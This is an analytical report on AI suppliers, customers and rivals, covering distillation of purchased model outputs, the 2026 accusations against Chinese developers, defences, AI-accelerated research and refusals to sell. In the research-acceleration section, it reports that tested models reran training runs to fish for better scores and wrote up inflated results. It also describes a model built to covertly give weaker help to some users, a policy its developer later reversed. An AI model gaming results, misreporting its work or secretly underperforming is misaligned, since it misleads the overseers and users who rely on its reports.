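Nadella thinks every company should take at least part of this route. On 14 June 2026 he published an essay called "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", according to SmarterX. In it he distinguishes human capital (the knowledge and judgement of a company's people) from token capital (the AI capability the company builds and owns). He told Stratechery that token capital includes weights and is "not a bunch of API calls".

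Nadella's essay proposes a test of whether a company can replace the general-purpose model it uses without losing the expertise it has built up around that model. To pass, the company needs private evaluations, a searchable store of its own knowledge, and practice environments in which a model can train on records of the company's work. It can then compare several suppliers' models on the same evaluations. Nadella argues that each improved workflow produces better training data, so companies that start early gain an advantage that will be hard to copy.

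A customer can instead let the supplier's agents run its workflows, keep few records of its own and lay off the people who used to do the work. Its output may rise faster than if it spent money on evaluations. But each year it knows less about how the work gets done, while the supplier may learn more.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that AI developers have strong reasons to encourage this. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever deals directly with the user, so developers want to replace the software companies that now sit between them and users. Developers also want records of real work to train on. The article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of OpenAI Codex tokens, and suggests that usage data are one reason for the subsidy. When Anthropic released Fable, it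 began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data it had promised some businesses it wouldn't keep. It said it wouldn't train on this data.

The article's main objection to Nadella is that a company that stays independent by withholding its data could lose its market before its token capital is worth anything, if competitors that share theirs get better results now. This risk is serious for a small company with strong competitors, but less so for a bank, whose customers, licence and deposits let it wait longer.

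Nadella also has a commercial interest in this advice. He agreed in the interview that the deepest customisation he describes works only with Microsoft's MAI models. A company that followed his advice on Microsoft's platform might replace its dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic with dependence on Microsoft, unless it could take its data, tests and tuned weights elsewhere.

### Signs that a purchase is building capability

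It is hard to tell from a company's AI spending whether it is becoming a dependent customer or a future competitor, because both can have the same monthly bill. It is more useful to count the employees who test, tune or train models, and to see whether that number rises or falls after the purchase. In the worked example, the software company that cut its research by 40% learned less than it would have without the service, even though its staff would have been using more AI than before.

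A customer building capability keeps its requests, answers and corrections in a usable form and has the legal right to use them. It also has its own evaluations, which it updates when a model fails in a new way. Logs that nobody has looked at since the contract began are worth much less.

A customer can test its ability to switch by comparing models on the same tasks. Suppose the bank's present model gets 90% of its test cases right, another supplier's gets 88% and a tuned open model gets 70%. The bank can change suppliers with little loss of accuracy, but it can't yet do without one. A customer with no evaluations can't run this test, which is a sign of dependence.

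A company could switch between Claude and GPT in an afternoon without employing anyone who has ever trained a model, so being able to switch doesn't show that it can build one. For a seller worried about its lead, the strongest sign that a customer is learning to build AI is a series of training runs that do better each time on the customer's private tests, especially if the customer has begun to train its own base models and has contracts for the computing power to continue. A customer that tunes an open model for loan files may stop buying from the seller, but it still depends on another developer for the next base model.

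## How rivals train models on the outputs they buy

Unlike a bank, a competing developer already has researchers, chips and its own model, so it can use purchased answers immediately. It does this by distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the answers of the competitor's model (the teacher). Developers also routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute is about developers that distill a competitor's model in violation of the terms of access.

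### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then it picks one. In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, the student learns to match those probabilities. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, given everything before it, and q(v) is the student's. The loss is zero when the two match exactly.

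API customers usually see only the tokens that the teacher picked. A student that learns from those minimises

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ),

where yₜ is the teacher's token at position t. The loss falls as the student gives higher probability to the words the teacher actually wrote. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better name for this practice, which is what most people now mean by distillation.

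Suppose a teacher model assigns a loan file probabilities of 70% for "approve", 25% for "refer" and 5% for "reject", but the customer sees only "approve". A student model trained on the probabilities learns from this one example that the case is doubtful. Without them, the customer would have to submit the same file about 475 times to estimate the 5% with a standard error of one percentage point. With enough samples, both methods produce the same student, but the second requires far more purchases.

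A student model can also learn more from a reasoning trace, the working that the teacher writes before its answer, than from the answer alone. The answer "Approve" is a single token, but the working behind it might run to 2,000 tokens and include the income figures the teacher compared and a mistake it corrected. The student can learn from every step instead of having to work out for itself how to reach the answer.

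Buyers can also use the teacher to write tasks or score answers for reinforcement learning. In this method, the student attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher.

### What transfers and what doesn't

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compared two ways of training the same model in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one copy of an open Alibaba model, with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and another copy on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with its own much bigger model, R1.

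| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Student, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap to the teacher in mathematics but only 43% in science, where a model needs more stored knowledge. The student's starting point also mattered a lot, as the same examples brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to only 28.9% in mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning to train on, which buyers of closed models usually don't get.

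The strongest model doesn't always produce the best training data. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data, found that models trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B performed better than those trained on outputs from R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the relevant tests. A seller that protects only its newest model may therefore still be selling access to older models whose outputs are good training data.

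Imitation works less well on long tasks. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, explains why. If a student has a small chance ε of departing from the teacher's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If the chance of departing from the teacher's behaviour at each step, ε, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. After a departure, the student is in a situation the teacher never got into, so it has no example to follow. A model trained by reinforcement learning has made such mistakes itself and has practised recovering from them. The formula exaggerates the problem a little, since many departures are harmless, but it explains why a student can do well on short test questions and badly on a day's work.

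Developers therefore tend to use distillation as a first step. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls a frontier model's outputs a fantastic way to start teaching a model to reason before reinforcement learning, but doesn't think Chinese developers would be badly held back without them. The buyer still has to supply the base model, chips and practice tasks.

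### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers and said it had detected new ways around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it had not agreed to these sales.

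| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic thinks it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

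Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. MeriTalk reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024. The agencies took the scale of the activity as a sign that it was deliberate and "systematic", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

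The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its work on R1. It denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training its newest model on Claude's outputs, according to Taboga.

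Several agencies and companies now make similar claims, so large-scale copying very likely took place. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained its small models in 2025 on about 800,000 examples it had made itself. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a very large collection by comparison, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number. Anthropic also has an interest in how much the copying helped, because it supports export controls on chips. It argued in the same post that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the controls have failed.

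### Kimi K3 as a test case

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that was about four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of long office projects, it came second to Fable 5.

Other results put K3 further behind the leading models. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. American and British government testers also tested K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3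 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is roughly what we would see if K3 had learned a lot from Claude, because ordinary customers get Claude with its safeguards on and can't buy many answers about exploiting software flaws. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

The main evidence for distillation is that K3 does well at coding, tool use and multi-step work, the same areas in which Moonshot allegedly collected outputs. That is suggestive, but every developer was working on those skills in 2026 because customers pay for them. Anthropic's count also stops in February, almost five months before K3 came out. A White House official said in July that Moonshot had both distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

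The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) discusses a Z.ai model that beat K3 on many tests with about a quarter of the parameters. Z.ai kept the base model from its previous version and added much more reinforcement learning, with more varied tasks. Lambert points out that a developer can't distil practice tasks, or the systems for running them at scale, from a competitor's answers. But it can buy the tasks, and American data companies have reportedly been selling them to Chinese developers.

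Lambert puts the most weight on release speed. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If an American developer holds a finished model for three months and Moonshot holds one for a week, a four-month gap between their public releases means a gap of almost seven months between the finished models.

Talent and published research explain some of the rest. Lambert credits Z.ai's ties to Tsinghua University and says Moonshot is especially strong at training base models. K3 activates only a small part of its network for each token and handles long inputs with a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is more sceptical that ingenuity can make up for a shortage of computing power. Many of the most important innovations came from developers with plenty of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay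 junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Followers can still replicate an innovation once someone else has found it.

The best way to compare these explanations would be to remove one input at a time, and something close to that began in the autumn. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because American defences against distillation had improved, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. It also reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres. Both claims come from unnamed people, and the second is a forecast, but they suggest that distillation saves Chinese developers some time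 and that rented chips save them more.

A company that trains its model on a rival's outputs can still lack the capacity to sell it to everyone who wants it. Within days of releasing a model close to the frontier, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

### What purchased outputs are worth

A rough calculation can show why people disagree so much about distillation. Suppose a developer buys 3.4 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, each with 4,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, each exchange costs 12 cents and the whole set costs $408,000. The federal agencies counted billions of tokens over millions of interactions, which implies shorter exchanges, so the true bill could be lower.

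Training on the set adds little to the cost, about $28,000. This assumes 50 billion parameters active at a time, two passes over all 27 billion tokens, and the same chip speed and rental price as in the earlier estimate of training costs.

The cost of developing a comparable model without buying outputs is much harder to estimate. If the developer needs a base model either way, and it takes 10²⁵ operations, that part costs $17 million in both cases. If the successful reinforcement learning run then costs $10 million, failed and exploratory runs cost a total of $100 million, and 50,000 automatically scored practice tasks cost $1,000 each, the developer spends $160 million on top of the base model. These are round numbers for illustration, and the benefit of buying outputs depends on how much of that work they replace.

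| Millions of dollars | No purchase | Outputs replace a tenth of the work | Outputs replace half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Own reinforcement learning and tasks | 160 | 144 | 80 |
| Purchased outputs and training on them | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 177 | 161 | 97 |

If the outputs replace only a tenth of the work, the developer saves about $36 for every dollar it spends on them, but its total cost falls by only 9%. So distillation can be a very good deal for the developer and still explain little of its progress, which is roughly Beren's and Lambert's position. If the outputs replace half the work, total cost falls by 45%, and Anthropic's description is closer to the truth.

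A distiller mostly saves the cost of finding out what works, so counting only successful runs would give a very different estimate of the savings. DeepSeek put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, less than the purchased outputs cost here. That figure leaves out the base model and earlier research, and outside analysts have questioned DeepSeek's cost claims.

For the seller this is a terrible trade. At an 85% margin it earns about $350,000, while the rival saves at least $16 million.

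### Defences and what they cost honest customers

Many sellers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, which withholds the most valuable training material while leaving the answer as useful as before. But a bank that has to explain to an applicant why it refused a loan then gets a summary it can't check against the actual reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't fully protect it. Lambert mentions a recent paper in which simple methods recovered hidden reasoning from frontier models, and wonders why American developers asked the government for help before fixing this.

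Sellers can also check who is buying. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because the fraudulent accounts most often came through those routes. Those programmes exist for people with little money or standing, so the extra paperwork falls on the customers least able to handle it.

Sellers monitor for large volumes of repetitive requests that concentrate on a few valuable skills, but honest customers can send similar traffic. A company testing its own product may send thousands of nearly identical requests, and, as a discussion on Latent Space points out, it's hard to tell from traffic whether someone intends to train on the answers. Suppose a seller has a million API accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts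 and 9,760 honest ones. Almost a third of the flagged accounts would be innocent, and some would belong to businesses that can't work without the service.

Finally, a seller can delay a release or limit it to approved customers. Distillers then have to train on an older model's outputs, but everyone else has to wait too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that this is unlikely to change much. It predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers such as Moonshot most, whereas large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

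Z.ai's delay is the best sign so far that defences work. Most sellers would probably accept annoying a few customers if it delayed a rival by two months a year. They would be less willing if large customers began to leave for a competitor with fewer checks.

### What the US government has done

American law gives sellers little help against rivals abroad who train on their models' outputs. Prosecutors can rarely use the main computer crime law against people overseas, and a company suing over trade secrets has to show that the rival's abilities came from the company's outputs (Huxiu, *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'*, 2026).

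The government has so far relied mostly on warnings. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory followed in September. Such a warning helps sellers and cloud companies recognise the same customer on several platforms, but it penalises no one.

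Congress has considered the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use export controls and sanctions to make distillation more expensive for foreign companies. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen also wanted the government to put the developers involved on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The licensing rule for overseas chips, in force since 19 November, may matter more than any of these measures, because a distiller needs chips to train the student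 model.

Any ban would have to separate copying from the ordinary distillation that nearly every developer does, and it would also have to deal with open models. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open models remove the need to use Claude or GPT as a teacher and may be easier to distil from. Anyone who has a model's weights can read its full probabilities and complete reasoning, which Anthropic's API customers don't get. A developer shut out by every American company could still learn from K3, including whatever K3 had learned from Claude.

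## Selling rivals a tool for AI research, and rules that exclude them

A developer that buys access to a frontier model can narrow the seller's lead without training on the model's outputs. If its engineers use the model to write training code, find bugs and run experiments, the developer's next model arrives sooner, and that model can speed up work on the one after it. Few products work like this, although machine tools and computers do to some extent, since engineers use them to build better ones.

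### How much a better tool speeds up research

Suppose AI does a fraction p of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

The work that a model can't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, a project might take 100 days without AI, including 60 days of work that a model can speed up. If the model is three times as fast as people, those 60 days become 20 and the project takes 60 days, which makes it 1.67 times as fast overall. If the model is five times as fast, the project takes 52 days and is 1.92 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would leave the other 40 days, so the project can't become more than 2.5 times as fast.

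Suppose the seller of the five-times model turns a rival away, and the rival uses the three-times model instead. Its projects take 60 days rather than 52, so it works about 13% more slowly. If it needs a year of unaided work to reach some goal, it gets there in 7.2 months instead of 6.2, so the refusal gains the seller about a month. A rival with no model would need the full year.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up, three-times model | Overall speed-up, five-times model | Speed lost by using the slower model |
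|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.67 | 1.92 | 13% |
| 90% | 2.50 | 3.57 | 30% |
| 99% | 2.94 | 4.81 | 39% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 5.00 | 40% |

The loss can be much bigger if the gap between the models is wider. If AI can speed up 99% of research work, a rival that has to use a model that does that work ten times faster, instead of one that does it fifty times faster, loses 73% of its overall research speed. If AI can speed up only 60% of the work, the rival loses 10%.

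The best model may also help with more of the work. If it speeds up 75% of the work fivefold while the next best speeds up 60% threefold, a rival using the next best works a third slower than it would with the best. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They would probably run more experiments as experiments got easier, and the benefit would grow until they ran out of chips.

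### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside a developer. By mid-August, its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of the company's models a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

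These figures mostly measure activity, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with them. The company's computing power grew over the same period, which would have led to more experiments anyway. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. A researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

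Anthropic has described a larger role for AI, saying in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder, a news site. The two companies may be counting different things, since a "direction" could be anything from next year's research plan to which bug to fix next.

Models have done much worse when outsiders tested them on whole research projects. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the paper describing the human method.

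By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for how much the model's method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from recalling earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a developer using these models would need researchers to check everything.

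Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. That suggests they have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. But this is one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Google DeepMind also says its Gemini 4 Argon model hasn't reached the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

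None of these sources gives values for p and s. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current models automate each one. Turning those ratings into a value for p would also require knowing how much time researchers spend on each task. The tests suggest that models now help a lot with code and debugging and much less with deciding what to try, which puts today's research nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

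That may not last, because models are rapidly getting better at AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the testing organisation METR, and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, refusing to sell that system to a rival would set the rival back by far more than a month.

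### Contract terms and ownership rules

A seller can exclude competitors most easily through its contract. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban on using its models' outputs. But violations are hard to detect because much of the work of building AI is ordinary software engineering. A request to speed up a data pipeline looks much the same from an AI developer as from a games company.

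Sellers also don't treat every customer that builds models as a competitor. OpenAI kept supplying Cursor, the coding company described earlier, after Cursor trained its own coding model. Sellers can decide case by case which customers they consider a threat.

An ownership rule is easier to apply because the seller doesn't have to work out what the customer is doing. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on sales in China to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported region. Some of these companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI.

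Anthropic was the first American AI company to limit sales to majority-Chinese-owned firms, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at risk in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6% of Anthropic's sales at the time.

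If the rule is meant to protect a technical lead, it is both too broad and too narrow. A Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore loses access to Claude even if it has never trained a model. A Chinese AI developer can still get access through fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic reported 24,000 of them five months later. The rule makes more sense as a response to Anthropic's other worry, that the Chinese government could force a company to hand over what it has.

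### Windsurf and Cursor

A customer can also become a competitor if a rival buys it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

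Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Its users could still use Claude by paying Anthropic directly and entering their own access keys. To keep those users, Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through, so the cutoff mainly inconvenienced a company that OpenAI never owned.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor in 2026 but did not carry it out. On 14 August SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models before then. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

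OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which are similar to xAI's own. Musk had also sued OpenAI and lost in May, which gave the two sides another reason for bad feeling.

When the deadline came on 12 November, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it agreed to keep its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI says the new contract has stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. It also says technical progress by the two teams made the deal possible, but it hasn't explained what that progress was.

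OpenAI had little leverage over Cursor, which said that only about 5% of its user traffic went to OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that the cutoff would also have hurt Cursor less in August than in June, because Cursor had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division in July.

A cutoff would also have done little to slow SpaceX's AI research. Most people who use OpenAI's models through Cursor are programmers at other companies, and they would have had to change tools or use their own API keys. SpaceX's researchers had their own models and could have bought access to other companies' models. If a seller is mainly worried about what a rival learns, limits on logging and training may therefore be more useful than cutting off the rival's customers, provided the seller can check that the rival obeys those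 limits.

### Covertly weaker help from Fable 5

Anthropic tried a different approach when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It sold the model to almost everyone but made it less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic explained this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. The affected work included building the systems that prepare training data, spreading a training run over many chips, and designing AI chips.

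Anthropic wouldn't tell users when it was limiting Fable 5's help with AI development. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less useful by changing its instructions, adjusting its internal signals or using a small add-on to its weights. For dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, Fable 5 openly passed the user to a weaker model. Stratechery quotes the passage at length. Anthropic expected the limits on AI development to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

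Anthropic cited safety as its reason, saying it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it also wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access, in an underhand way, to the best models for his work, and said it made Anthropic look anti-science. Dean Ball thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate danger to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, said the limits would affect people who work on AI for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

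Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. The formula supports his point about the imbalance. In the 60% example, a leader with the five-times model does 1.92 years' worth of unaided research in a year, while a rival with the three-times model does 1.67. The policy might have slowed the field as a whole, as Anthropic wanted, but it would also have widened Anthropic's lead, and an outsider couldn't tell which aim mattered more to the company.

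The secrecy made the policy potentially much more harmful than a refusal. A developer that knows it has the weaker model can switch to another, but one that doesn't know may spend weeks tracking down bugs the model left in, or drop a good idea because a badly written experiment failed. If this made the 60 days of AI-assisted work in the example take 75, the project would take 115 days, longer than with no AI at all. This is a worst case, since Anthropic said Claude would still respond helpfully.

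Such limits could also affect customers who weren't competitors. If a seller with 300,000 business customers limited one in a thousand, it would affect 300, far more than the number of companies that train frontier models. Stratechery argued that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to change its models silently to get the policies it wanted, which any buyer would count as a risk in a supplier, whether or not it had been limited.

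Anthropic gave way within about two days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It said it had kept the safeguard hidden because it wanted to release the model quickly. It explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, with few false alarms. Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

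Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop as well. Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards might block honest requests more often while it was improving the safeguards.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards made it refuse some prompts or send them to Opus 4.8. This happened every time on one test, ProgramBench. The safeguards for cybersecurity and biology can also trigger the switch to Opus 4.8, so these results don't show how often the limits on AI development were the cause.

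### Rivals that can buy elsewhere

In June, Fable 5 was well ahead of the other models on sale. Stratechery's writer found that it made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". A developer turned away that month was probably at a real disadvantage, but the disadvantage shrank as soon as other companies caught up.

By September Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used web programming framework, had tested 17 models on 21 coding tasks, three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% of its runs, Kimi K3 in 90% and Opus 4.8 in 79%. On these tasks, a developer that Anthropic sent to Opus 4.8 would have done better with K3, an open-weight model. K3 trails by more on other tests, and web programming differs from AI research, but much of the code that AI researchers write is no more specialized than the code in these tasks.

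The two strongest public models were also roughly level by November. If Anthropic's model speeds up the 60 days of work fivefold and OpenAI's speeds it up 4.8-fold, a developer that Anthropic turns away and that uses OpenAI's model instead finishes half a day later.

A seller that excludes rivals on its own therefore does least to slow the ones that worry it most, because OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all have strong models of their own. Small developers and university researchers lose more, since they have fewer alternatives and less money to test them, but they are much less likely to overtake a leading company. A refusal to sell would slow a serious competitor a lot only if one company's model were far better than every other and could do most of the research itself, or if all the leading sellers refused together and no open model were nearly as good.

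### What competition law might say

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception is for companies with monopoly power. In Aspen Skiing (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of a resort's four ski mountains and had ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In Trinko (2004), the Court made clear that this exception is narrow.

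Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf looks a little like the Aspen Skiing case, since Anthropic ended a profitable arrangement with a willing buyer. But Windsurf could switch to Google's models, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had a monopoly. OpenAI would have had the same defence over Cursor, and could also have pointed to its complaint about broken contracts. A seller might also have a reason to refuse other than harming a competitor, such as a shortage of computing power or a real safety concern.

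European law also applies mainly to dominant companies. Under the traditional test, such a company has to supply a competitor only if the competitor could not manage without the product, and most AI developers today could. However, in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's top court dropped that requirement for platforms that their owners built for other companies to use. An excluded customer might argue that an API is such a platform, but would still have to show that the seller was dominant.

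Since September 2025, Europe's rules on switching between cloud services have let customers leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data with them. The Next Web points out that these rules protect a customer who wants to leave, but not one whose supplier ends the service. No court has yet decided whether the rules cover access to a model over an API.

The law is much stricter if competitors agree to refuse a customer. American courts can treat that as an illegal boycott even when none of the companies has a monopoly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each separately turn away a developer they considered reckless, but an agreement to do so would expose them to lawsuits unless the government required or authorised it.

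## Past sales of advanced technology and how fast buyers caught up

Companies have sold frontier AI services for only a few years, so nobody can yet see how such sales affect a lead over a decade or more. Sales of older technologies have longer records. For jet engines, transistors, trains and cotton machinery, it is fairly clear what the buyers could already do, what they copied and how long that took, but it is much harder to say what would have happened without the sale.

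### Rolls-Royce engines and the MiG-15

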